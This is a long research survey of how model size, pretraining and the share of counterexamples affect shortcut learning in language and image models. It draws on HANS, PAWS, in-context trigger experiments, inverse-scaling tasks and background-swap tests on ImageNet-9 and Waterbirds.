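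*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses ordinary training, without reweighting, and proves a trade-off between reliance on the shortcut and error on test data that resemble the training data. Relying on the shortcut can lower that error, so a model can improve on ordinary test sets without any pressure to stop using the shortcut.

### Cues planted in a prompt

Language models can learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters (in-context learning). In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model picks up a shortcut this way. They gave each model four labelled texts, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and added a trigger to the end of every example with one of the two labels. The trigger was a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They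 then added the same trigger to test texts with the other label and measured how far accuracy fell.

The experiments covered two sizes of GPT2 and four of OPT, on three datasets of reviews and one of offensive posts. Averaging the OPT results over the four datasets gives the following, in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy without triggers | Drop with the word | Drop with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
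| OPT-1.3B | 84.1 | 8.8 | 29.6 |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7 | 5.4 | 30.9 |
| OPT-6.7B | 86.8 | 9.4 | 29.5 |
| OPT-13B | 90.0 | 18.9 | 32.9 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. With a trigger word, the largest of their four models lost about twice as much accuracy as any other. On SST2 film reviews, it had the highest accuracy of the four on clean text (96.0%) and the lowest on text with the trigger word (75.4%). But among the three smaller models, the loss had no consistent relation to size, and a trigger sentence reduced accuracy about equally in all four.

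The GPT2 comparison looks more dramatic but is weaker evidence. The trigger word lowered GPT2-large's accuracy by an average of 33.7 points across the three review sets, and GPT2-base's by only 1.0. But GPT2-base scored between 50% and 52% on these two-way tasks without a trigger, so it was guessing and had little accuracy to lose. Because it couldn't learn the task from four examples, it can't be expected to have learned the shortcut from them either.

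Tang and colleagues also report the trend for information extraction, but the OPT results don't support it. The models had to find a director's name in a question about films, and the trigger was symbols or words placed around the name. The word trigger lowered the smallest OPT model's score by 15.6 points and the largest's by 6.6.

In a control where the prompt had triggers but the test text had none, accuracy changed by less than 5 points in all but one case, where it rose by 6.4. The drops seen when the test text also had triggers therefore come from models following the trigger, not from the trigger making the prompt worse overall. In prompts with eight examples, a trigger in one example lowered accuracy more than a trigger in four.

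It is hard to call this behaviour a plain mistake, because the trigger matches the label in every example in the prompt, just as the sentiment does. A person would ignore the trigger, knowing that reviews are labelled for opinion. The strongest reason to expect larger models to be more vulnerable here is that skill at finding patterns in a prompt helps a model find the trigger as well as the sentiment.

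A public contest produced similar results with correctly labelled examples. The contest, described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), offered prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse, and gave awards to 11 of 99 entries. Two of the winning tasks include solved examples with a misleading pattern.

In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. In the ten solved examples, everyone who took a good bet won and everyone who took a bad one lost. In the final question, David has a 94% chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6% chance of winning 5, and he wins. The bet loses about 47 dollars on average, so the correct answer is no, but a model that judges by the outcome answers yes. Small models scored at about chance. Larger ones scored below chance, and the decline was strong for the models from DeepMind and Anthropic.

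The other task, Repetitive Algebra, shows the model nine solved equations with the answer 39 and a tenth with the answer 35, then has it solve one whose answer is 39. In some model families, larger models copied the most recent answer more often, while in others larger models did better.

McKenzie and colleagues think that small models can neither do the real task nor spot the pattern, and that somewhat larger ones can spot the pattern before they can do the task. They offer a related explanation for a third winner, Into the Unknown, in which a model chooses the piece of information that would help answer a question. The wrong choice repeats something already in the description, so it resembles the overlap cue in HANS. In most model families, larger models chose the repeated information more often.

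If that explanation is right, performance should recover once models are large enough to manage the real task. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran all 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters. As size increased, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, and kept falling on four, including Into the Unknown. When the prompt contained one solved example, accuracy on Into the Unknown also turned upward at the largest size, and when that example included written reasoning steps, accuracy rose steadily with size. GPT-4 did well on both Hindsight Neglect and Into the Unknown and was nearly perfect on Repetitive Algebra.

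### LLaMA2 and the overlap rules

The strongest challenge to the idea that increasing a model's size eliminates shortcut reliance comes from HANS, the test on which fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa models improved with size. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a set of tests, Shortcut Suite, from HANS and altered MNLI pairs. They did no fine-tuning and prompted chat models in four ways: with instructions only, with three solved MNLI examples, and with a request to reason step by step, both with and without examples. Meta's openly available LLaMA2-Chat models come in three sizes.

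The table shows their results averaged over the three HANS rules. The first number is percent accuracy on the counterexamples, and the second is the HEUR score.

| Prompt | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 37.3 / 32.8 | 16.3 / 81.9 | 43.1 / 25.6 |
| Three solved examples | 56.0 / 2.6 | 24.3 / 68.1 | 2.8 / 97.0 |
| Step by step, no examples | 40.7 / 25.0 | 57.7 / −2.3 | 46.6 / 25.4 |
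| Step by step, with examples | 38.2 / 32.7 | 40.3 / 25.4 | 52.9 / 22.2 |

With three solved examples, larger models clearly relied more on overlap. The largest model called nearly every pair an entailment and behaved almost exactly like a fine-tuned BERT-tiny. When the solved examples included reasoning, the trend reversed, and the largest model relied on overlap least.

Yuan and colleagues also report that LLaMA2-Chat gets worse with size when it has only instructions, but their numbers only partly support this. The middle model, with 13 billion parameters, is far worse than the smallest, while the largest is the best of the three. Step-by-step reasoning without examples helps the 13-billion model enormously, but results still don't consistently improve or worsen with size.

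The smallest model's good scores mean less than they seem to. On ordinary MNLI pairs with three labels in equal numbers, it got only about 40% right with solved examples, against 33% for guessing, so its HEUR score of 2.6 looks like the result of near-random guessing. The 13-billion model got 59.1% right on the same pairs, so models seem to acquire the shortcut along with some skill at the task. That explains part of the trend, but not why the 70-billion model, at 57.8%, did so much worse on the counterexamples than the 13-billion one.

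LLaMA3 shows the same pattern in milder form. With instructions only, the 70-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary MNLI (74.5% to 62.2%) and on lexical overlap counterexamples (96.8% to 89.2%), but did worse on counterexamples to the constituent rule (11.1% to 40.1%). With step-by-step reasoning, the larger model scored 71.6% on the constituent counterexamples and the smaller model scored 68.6%.

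GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published, was the most capable model in the suite. With instructions only, it scored between 73.5% and 100% on counterexamples to the three rules, better than any LLaMA2 model. But it was sensitive to a different cue. When Yuan and colleagues ended each hypothesis with an irrelevant true statement containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", GPT-4's score fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. LLaMA2-Chat-70B's score fell only from 57.7% to 52.4%, so GPT-4's large advantage nearly disappeared on these pairs.

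### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer work confirms that capable models still use shortcuts, but it gives little support to a general rule that larger models use them more. The clearest comparison by size uses shortcuts deliberately added to the training data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious cue. On one instruction-following task, with training on pairs of better and worse answers, raising the share from 10% to 90% lowered the 70-billion model's score from 42.4% to 38.2% and the 3-billion model's from 37.4% to 35.8%. The larger model lost more but still scored higher. With training on model answers instead, at the 90% share, the 70-billion model scored slightly lower than the 3-billion model, at 31.4% against 33.8%.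 These gaps are too small to establish a trend in either direction.

Many recent studies vary how long a model reasons instead of how large it is. They use reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave such models questions with an obvious answer and irrelevant material in the middle. One question mentions an apple and an orange, adds some probability statements, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 answered nearly all of these questions correctly with little reasoning and 85 to 90% with more. When DeepSeek R1 chose how long to reason, its accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much steadier.

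A distractor is not quite a shortcut, because it doesn't correlate with the answer in any training data. Gema and colleagues tested something closer to a shortcut with a grade-prediction task, in which longer reasoning moved models from sensible assumptions towards plausible but wrong features. Solved examples in the prompt largely corrected this. They also tested models on the tasks from the earlier contest, where longer reasoning did little harm, so the failures of very long reasoning are apparently different from the ones that appeared as models grew.

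*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found a similar effect with misleading documents in the prompt. With these documents, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model tested. Without them, longer reasoning helped on two of the four benchmarks. Step-by-step reasoning often removed the effect of a cue in LLaMA2, but these results make it less likely that it does so reliably. A few steps can help a model check its initial answer, but hundreds more may lead it to rely on the misleading material again.

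Two studies report that strong models still depend on cues learned in training. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 misleading patterns to test 15 models that answer questions about images, and even the best model often followed the pattern. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models link the grammatical form of a question to its subject area and lose accuracy when the two no longer match. Its evidence for GPT-4o and Llama 4 is speculative because the researchers couldn't confirm that these models were trained on the dataset in which the link occurs. The study tested no reasoning models.

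So the older trend does not always hold. It reversed on several contest tasks once models grew large enough, and it depended on the prompt for LLaMA2. The earlier comparisons by size, on questions about rivers and on replaced nouns, also gave conflicting results. Nearly all the models named in these studies are from 2025 or earlier, so the newest systems could behave differently.

### Which shortcuts reach the labels

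A shortcut learned in fine-tuning persists across inputs because fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, while a shortcut caused by a prompt disappears with the prompt. Yuan and colleagues showed how easily a prompt can change GPT-3.5's reliance on a shortcut. With instructions only, the model got 83.8% of lexical overlap counterexamples right. Adding three solved examples from MNLI lowered that to 38.7%, while three from the challenge set itself raised it to 90.3%.

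In weak-to-strong training, the teacher's shortcuts come from pretraining and fine-tuning, so the relevant evidence is the results of Sagawa and colleagues and the HANS scores of fine-tuned models. Tang and colleagues' triggers are weak evidence about such a teacher, but they matter when a chat model labels data from instructions and a few solved examples. A larger model may then be the worse choice, as LLaMA2-Chat-70B was with three examples and no reasoning, and whoever chooses the examples can introduce the shortcut without noticing.

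Training by reinforcement learning can also leave a lasting shortcut. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) planted a meaningless marker in factual questions, which the model learned to answer with a search engine. When the marker later appeared in maths problems, the model made many more needless searches. The reverse experiment, with a marker for running code planted in maths questions, had almost no effect. During training, the model had improved at the factual questions but hardly at all at the maths, so a shortcut may form only where the model is learning something.

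Sagawa and colleagues' argument about memorisation also applies to the strong student, since it fine-tunes on labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 sentence pairs, a student that follows the overlap rule has to memorise 100 of the teacher's labels, while one that learned the real relation has to memorise 400. If training favours less memorisation, a student large enough to fit every label should learn the rule. But this holds only if training continues until the student fits every label, because a student that stops earlier needn't memorise either set.

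## Parameters, pretraining or counterexamples in the training data

The size comparisons on HANS and PAWS do not separate the effects of the number of parameters, the amount of pretraining text, and how much a model learns from the few counterexamples in its fine-tuning data. The remedy could be a bigger model, more pretraining or a better training set, depending on which factor matters.

### Varying size and pretraining text

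Tu and colleagues varied the number of parameters and the amount of pretraining text. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa in two sizes on MNLI and, separately, on the Quora questions. They also trained BERT-base from random weights, with no pretraining. They trained every model for 20 epochs and kept the version that did best on ordinary held-out data. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five random seeds.

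| Model | Parameters | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base from scratch | 110M | None | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 110M | 16 GB | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 340M | 16 GB | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 160 GB | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 160 GB | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

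More parameters alone are evidently not enough to beat chance on HANS. Without pretraining, BERT-base scores 50%, which is chance, despite its 110 million parameters. The pretrained BERT-tiny, with 4.4 million, also scores 50% and is about as accurate on MNLI.

Among the pretrained models, more parameters and more pretraining text both improve scores on HANS. Tripling BERT's parameters adds 8.9 points, and moving from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base, which has ten times the text, adds 11.6. Going from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large adds only 3.0 points, so the gains overlap. The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa doesn't isolate the effect of more text, because RoBERTa also drops one of BERT's two pretraining tasks.

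Adding parameters or pretraining does little on PAWS. BERT without pretraining scores higher than pretrained BERT-base and about the same as BERT-large. RoBERTa-base has the highest score, 42.6%, which is still below random guessing. RoBERTa-large scores lower than RoBERTa-base, but its runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

### Removing the counterexamples

Tu and colleagues argue that pretrained models do better on HANS because they learn more from the counterexamples in MNLI, and that they cannot extrapolate to patterns missing from the training data. To test this, Tu and colleagues ranked the non-entailed MNLI pairs by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. They deleted the pairs with the most overlap first, starting with the 727 in which every hypothesis word appears in the premise. As a control, they deleted equal numbers of random pairs.

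Random deletion left HANS accuracy unchanged, but deleting the high-overlap pairs lowered it for every model. Once 6.4% of the training data had been removed this way, most pretrained models scored close to 50%, like the models without pretraining. RoBERTa-large did slightly better than the rest.

The test is less precise than it looks because 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, roughly 35 times the 727 full counterexamples. Deleting that many pairs weakens the evidence against the shortcut and also makes overlap a more reliable predictor of entailment in the pairs that remain.

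A smaller deletion gives clearer evidence. Tu and colleagues found that training BERT-base on the Quora questions together with three inference datasets raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. They then deleted 228 of the 364,000 Quora pairs, under 0.1%, choosing pairs that have the same words but different meanings. Accuracy fell to 38.2%, which erased most of the gain, while deleting 228 random pairs left it at 44.3%.

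About 85% of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI break the lexical overlap rule, which leaves only about 110 for the other two HANS rules, subsequence and constituent. BERT-base gets 75.8% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, 59.1% on the constituent part and 52.7% on the subsequence part, so it does best where the training data has the most counterexamples. But RoBERTa-base beats it by 11 to 13 points on all three parts, so more pretraining seems to help about equally whether there are some 600 counterexamples or far fewer.

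Another approach keeps the model fixed and gives the counterexamples more weight. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) trained a simple model that ignores word order and collected the 63,390 MNLI pairs that it either never learned or learned and then got wrong again. In MNLI as a whole, the two sentences of a pair share more words when one entails the other. In this subset they share fewer, so it is rich in counterexamples.

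After fine-tuning BERT-base on all of MNLI, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained it for three more epochs on this subset alone. HANS accuracy rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, compared with 63.6% after extra training on 63,390 random pairs. MNLI accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The 7.6-point gain on HANS is nearly as large as the one Tu and colleagues got by tripling BERT's parameters. The same procedure raised PAWS accuracy from 34.5% to 48.8%, which is more than any change of model raised it in the table above.

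### Why counterexamples need more epochs, and PAWS more counterexamples

Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and tracked non-entailed MNLI pairs with at least 80% overlap separately from the rest. The training loss on these pairs took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero, much longer than on the average pair. On held-out data, accuracy levelled off around epoch 10 on the high-overlap pairs and around epoch 5 overall. HANS accuracy rose until about epoch 10.

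A likely reason is that counterexamples are rare. Only about one MNLI pair in 540 is a full counterexample, and BERT-base was trained on batches of 32 pairs, so one appeared about every 17 batches. In the other batches, following the overlap rule adds little to the loss. Once the model fits the majority of pairs well, they contribute little to further updates, and counterexamples make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

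If so, researchers who stop training when ordinary validation accuracy levels off do so before the model has learned much from the counterexamples. Tu and colleagues call for other ways of choosing when to stop. They chose their own models by ordinary accuracy, so longer training may produce higher HANS scores than they report.

PAWS is harder partly because the Quora training data has only 247 pairs with the same words and different meanings, compared with 727 in MNLI. Models also seem to learn less from each one. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models directly on up to 11,990 examples from each challenge set. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly and reached only around 90% with all the examples.

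They attribute the difference to the pairs themselves. HANS pairs come from templates, while classifying PAWS pairs often depends on fine details of grammar. PAWS sentences are also more complex, with parse trees averaging 11.4 levels deep, compared with 7.5 for HANS. The accuracy of BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on PAWS fell as sentences became longer and trees deeper. If several thousand examples still leave models at 90% accuracy, it's not surprising that 247 make little difference, whatever the model's size.

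### Did the advantage exist before fine-tuning?

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar accept that larger models learn more from counterexamples, but suspect that the ability comes from pretraining. They reason that counterexamples are a rare kind of text within a dataset, so a model that already handles rare text well should learn them more easily.

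To test this, they took 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles written in June 2022, after the models' pretraining. They ranked the sentences by the average probability that three sizes of GPT-2 gave them, and called the top fifth probable and the bottom fifth improbable. They then measured each model's perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the correct word in each position.

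| Model | Perplexity, probable sentences | Perplexity, improbable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 13.9 | 75.6 |
| BERT-mini | 5.6 | 31.7 |
| BERT-medium | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| BERT-base | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| BERT-large | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.2 | 9.4 |

Going from BERT-base to BERT-large lowers perplexity by 4% on the probable sentences and by 15% on the improbable ones. For RoBERTa, the reductions are 8% and 33%. Bandel and colleagues speculate that larger models can memorise more rare patterns during pretraining, and that this later helps them learn from counterexamples.

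The evidence for it is indirect. Perplexity cannot go below 1, so the models have little room to improve on probable sentences. On a logarithmic scale, which is closer to what the models optimise in pretraining, the contrast shrinks to about 4% against 7% for BERT and 10% against 15% for RoBERTa. The account also has trouble with the smaller BERTs. Perplexity on improbable sentences falls by a factor of nearly five from BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, yet their HANS accuracy stayed near 50% in *Generalization in NLI*. Perhaps the skill helps only past some threshold.

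This account is compatible with the one from Tu and colleagues. Their deletion tests show that pretrained models need counterexamples, and Bandel and colleagues offer a reason why a larger model would need fewer.

### Changing the amount of text and keeping the size fixed

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of pretraining text more directly. They pretrained RoBERTa models from scratch on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books, with three models for each amount. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimated was pretrained on about 30 billion words. All the models pretrained on 10 million words or more have 125 million parameters, so size cannot explain the differences between them. The 1-million-word models have 45 million parameters.

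Each fine-tuning task pairs a linguistic feature with a surface feature. For example, every training sentence with label 1 has its main verb in the "-ing" form and contains the word "the", while sentences with label 0 have neither. A model can fit these labels perfectly using either feature, so the test sentences have only one of the two, which shows which feature the model learned to use. Warstadt and colleagues combined four linguistic features with five surface features to make 20 such tasks.

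They score each model with the correlation between its answers and the linguistic rule. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 means it always follows the surface rule, and 0 means it favours neither. They also ran versions of the experiment in which 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences were counterexamples, labelled by the linguistic rule.

| Pretraining words | Share of counterexamples at which the linguistic rule takes over |
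|---|---|
| 1 million | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Already partly at 0% |

The models pretrained on little text did not simply lack the linguistic features. In control tasks, where only one feature predicts the label, most models learned nearly every feature. The exceptions were recognising adjectives and recognising one grammatical construction, which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly. So a model can represent a linguistic feature long before it tends to use it over a simpler cue, and much of the benefit of further pretraining is that the model comes to prefer the linguistic feature.

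The preference was far from complete even in RoBERTa-base, which still followed the surface rule much of the time when its training data had no counterexamples. It also depended on the cue, since hardly any model relied on sentence length, while most models strongly preferred a cue based on capital letters in every word.

The 727 full counterexamples in MNLI make up 0.19% of its training pairs. In the experiment by Warstadt and colleagues, that share would be too small for a model pretrained on 100 million words, near the turning point for one pretrained on a billion, and more than enough for RoBERTa-base. BERT was pretrained on about 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so its intermediate HANS score fits this pattern. The analogy is only rough, because inference depends on much more than one grammatical feature and the experiment's tasks use sentences from templates. RoBERTa-base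 is also a single model that another team pretrained on more varied sources, so the amount of text may not fully explain its lead.

The content of the pretraining text matters too. In *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2021) pretrained copies of a 41-million-parameter RoBERTa on about 100 million tokens of English, a smaller amount of Kannada (a language of southern India), or artificial sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned the copies on English tasks, including QNLI, in which the model judges whether a passage contains the answer to a question. For a challenge set, they replaced the passage with a copy of the question, so the words overlap completely but the copy doesn't answer the question.

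| Pretraining | QNLI accuracy | Challenge set accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 0.1 |
| English | 84.5 | 64.8 |
| Kannada | 76.8 | 8.6 |
| Number sequences with a nested structure | 79.4 | 1.0 |

The model pretrained on nested number sequences does better on QNLI than the one pretrained on Kannada, but relies almost entirely on overlap. General practice at finding relations between tokens improves performance on the task without reducing reliance on the shortcut. Knowledge of English seems to reduce it. However, every example in the challenge set has the same correct label, and repeated questions are an unusual input, so 64.8% is hard to interpret on its own.

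On PAWS, the type of pretraining made almost no difference. All six models for which Chiang and Lee report results scored between 42.7 and 44.0. These appear to be F1 scores, which combine the share of "paraphrase" answers that are right with the share of real paraphrases found. A model that answered "paraphrase" for every pair would score 44.0, so these models apparently gave that answer for nearly every pair.

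### Chance differences between runs

McCoy and colleagues compared 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT-base, and the spread in their results can be used to estimate how far chance can distort a comparison of model sizes. On the lexical overlap counterexamples in HANS, the copies averaged 28% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 12 points.

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the difference between two single runs of this same model has a standard deviation of about 17 points, so a gap of 17 points or more would appear by chance about a third of the time. With five runs on each side, the standard deviation of the difference in averages falls to under 8 points. Comparing a single run of a small model with a single run of a large one is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size unless the gap is very large.

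The variation is smaller on the rest of HANS. The standard deviations are 2 points on counterexamples to the subsequence rule and 4 on those to the constituent rule, and accuracy on the entailed pairs hardly varies. The lexical overlap counterexamples are a sixth of the set, so they add only about 2 points of variation to overall HANS accuracy. The overall score is therefore steadier for comparing models than the HEUR score on the lexical overlap part.

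Tu and colleagues report a gap of 8.9 points on HANS between BERT-base and BERT-large. Given five runs per model and the reported spread, that gap is nearly six times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. On PAWS, RoBERTa-large trails RoBERTa-base by 3.1 points, which is only 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance.

Repeating the fine-tuning doesn't remove chance effects from pretraining. All 100 copies began from the same pretrained BERT, and McCoy and colleagues expect that repeating the pretraining too would increase the variation. Most comparisons of BERT-base and BERT-large use one released model of each size, so they sample only one pretraining run per size, however many times the researchers fine-tune. Warstadt and colleagues are an exception, using three pretrained models for each amount of text up to a billion words.

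McCoy and colleagues think the variation arises because many solutions fit the training data about equally well, and the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one a run reaches. That agrees with other evidence that MNLI contains too few counterexamples to determine which solution a model learns.

### When imbalance helps a deeper model

The effect of model size can also depend on the share of counterexamples. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained tiny transformers (the type of network behind BERT) without pretraining. Each input is a list of five whole numbers from 0 to 19, and the label is whether their sum is odd or even. The shortcut is whether the largest number is odd or even.

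They varied the share of training lists on which the shortcut gives the right label. At 50%, the shortcut carries no information about the label, and at 90%, one list in ten is a counterexample. They ran each setting with 30 random seeds and counted a run as successful if the model got all 2,048 test counterexamples right in at least one check during training. The table gives the share of successful runs. An attention head is a part of the model that combines information from different positions in the list.

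| Model | Shortcut right on 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 33% | 7% | 0% |
| One layer, two heads | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| Two layers, one head | 10% | 27% | 53% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 43% | 77% |

More imbalance helps the two-layer models but keeps the one-layer models on the shortcut. Chou and Hoang explain this through gradients, which determine how training changes each parameter. When the shortcut is right on 90% of the lists, the model learns it quickly and its loss on those lists falls almost to zero, so they produce almost no gradient, while the counterexamples still produce large ones. In the two-layer, two-head model at 90%, the gradient from the counterexamples was on average about 17 times as large as that from the other lists. Chou and Hoang think the second layer can learn the real rule while the first still holds the shortcut.

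In the one-layer, one-head model, the ratio was 8.8, close to the 9 that the ratio of examples predicts. If these are average gradients for each group, a ratio of 9 also means that the two groups cancel out, because the larger group has nine times as many lists, each with a ninth of the gradient in the opposite direction. The one-layer model would then get no net push towards the real rule, despite the larger gradient from each counterexample.

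This account resembles what Tu and colleagues saw in BERT, where the loss on counterexamples fell last. But several features of the experiment limit how far it generalises:

- At 50%, the two-layer, two-head model failed without having learned much of the shortcut, so the failure looks like trouble learning odd and even sums rather than reliance on a cue.
- A single perfect check was enough to count as success. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs of the two-layer, two-head model succeeded at 90%, but 15 of them later fell back to near-shortcut performance.
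- Depth did not always help. In a version with three labels and the largest number as the shortcut, a one-layer model succeeded in 50% of runs at its best setting and no two-layer model in more than 27%.

Chou and Hoang also note that their mechanistic evidence is correlational. Their result seems to conflict with work on Waterbirds and CelebA, where deleting majority examples to balance the groups helped large models, possibly because the odd-even rule has no noise, so a model that learns it has nothing left to memorise. Chou and Hoang did not test any of the standard methods for balancing data.

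### An experiment that would separate the factors

The share and difficulty of counterexamples best explain why models of all sizes gain on HANS and hardly any gain on PAWS. Pretraining best explains how few counterexamples a model needs, since Warstadt and colleagues found large differences between models with the same number of parameters. The evidence that the number of parameters matters separately is weaker. BERT-large and BERT-base were pretrained on the same text, but the larger model learned more from it, so its advantage may come entirely from what it learned in pretraining.

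None of these experiments varies all three factors together. Researchers could do so by pretraining a single architecture in three sizes on three amounts of the same text, three times each, for 27 models. They would then fine-tune each model five times on each of three versions of MNLI, with no full counterexamples, the existing 727, or ten times as many. They would need to keep the total number of pairs the same and train until accuracy on held-out counterexamples stopped improving. This would take 405 fine-tuning runs, compared with the 3,471 that Warstadt and colleagues ran, though pretraining the largest models would be expensive.

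The version with no counterexamples would test whether pretrained models can extrapolate to a pattern that the training data lacks. Tu and colleagues think they cannot, so they expect every model to score near 50% on HANS. But the RoBERTa-base results from Warstadt and colleagues suggest that a model with enough pretraining text would sometimes prefer the real relation.

Researchers could isolate the effect of parameter count by comparing models of different sizes that have the same perplexity on improbable sentences. If the larger models no longer did better on HANS, their advantage would have come from pretraining, as Bandel and colleagues suspect. If they still did better, the extra parameters would be helping during fine-tuning. Repeating the comparison at each share of counterexamples would also show whether the effect of size changes direction, as Chou and Hoang found.

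## Image models and misleading backgrounds

As in text, larger pretrained image models usually depend less on the background than smaller ones, and adding parameters without pretraining doesn't help. But pretraining data can matter as much as size. In a 2026 test with two misleading cues per picture, larger models did no better on average.

An image model has a backbone, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and a final classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Depending on the study, a "weaker" image model may have a smaller backbone, less pretraining or a different kind of pretraining.

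### Accuracy and the background gap on ImageNet-9

To swap backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues cut out each object with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings. They made each new background from another picture by removing the box around its object and filling the hole with copies of the largest strip of background outside the box. They avoided neural networks that fill in missing areas, because these might fill the hole in a picture of a flower with an insect.

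They compared five models pretrained on all of ImageNet with five trained only on ImageNet pictures of the nine classes. The table gives accuracy in percent on original pictures and on pictures whose background was replaced with one from a picture of the same class (Mixed-Same) or a random class (Mixed-Rand).

| Training data | Original pictures | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
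| All of ImageNet | 91.0 | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 |
| All of ImageNet | 95.6 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 |
| All of ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| All of ImageNet | 95.8 | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 |
| All of ImageNet | 96.8 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 |
| Nine classes | 86.7 | 76.2 | 54.2 | 22.0 |
| Nine classes | 95.7 | 86.7 | 69.4 | 17.3 |
| Nine classes (ResNet-50) | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |
| Nine classes | 97.2 | 90.6 | 78.0 | 12.6 |
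| Nine classes | 97.6 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 13.0 |

In both halves of the table, more accurate models tend to have a smaller gap. "Weaker" here means less accurate, since the models differ in architecture as well as size.

The two ResNet-50 models have almost the same accuracy on original pictures, but the gap is more than twice as large for the one trained on nine classes. An ordinary test set would not reveal this difference, much as MNLI validation accuracy hides differences on HANS. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training pictures explain the smaller gap after ImageNet pretraining. Training on 144 classes instead of nine narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and varying the number of training pictures from a quarter of ImageNet-9 to four times its size barely changed it. They left the cause of the smaller gap open.

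Models with higher ImageNet accuracy were also better at guessing the class from the background alone, though this ability improved more slowly than accuracy on the mixed pictures. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a model answer with the background's class.

### Larger backbones with similar pretraining

In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) varied the size and pretraining of image models separately. They trained models of different depths and widths on Waterbirds and CelebA, from either pretrained or random weights, until the models fit nearly all the training pictures. Their results do not conflict with those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that overparameterization was harmful under reweighting, because Pham, Chan and colleagues used ordinary training.

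For pretrained models, worst-group error on Waterbirds fell steadily with size and was about 18% lower for the 152-layer ResNet than for the 18-layer one. Size made no difference without pretraining, which matches the result for BERT-base without pretraining on HANS. On CelebA, size had almost no effect even for pretrained models, so the benefit of size also depends on the task.

*A²* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) gives a cleaner test of size. It used DINOv2, a family of vision transformers (ViTs) pretrained on images without labels, and trained only a final classifier on top of the frozen backbones. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 72.7% with the smallest backbone (21 million parameters) and 92.8% with the largest (1.1 billion). The largest also scored 6 to 27 points higher on four other test sets.

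Even the smallest DINOv2 model relies on its shortcut far less than BERT-tiny, which shows near-total reliance when tested on HANS. One reason may be that counterexamples are much more common in Waterbirds. By the counts in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023), they make up 240 of the training pictures, or 5%, compared with under 0.2% in MNLI.

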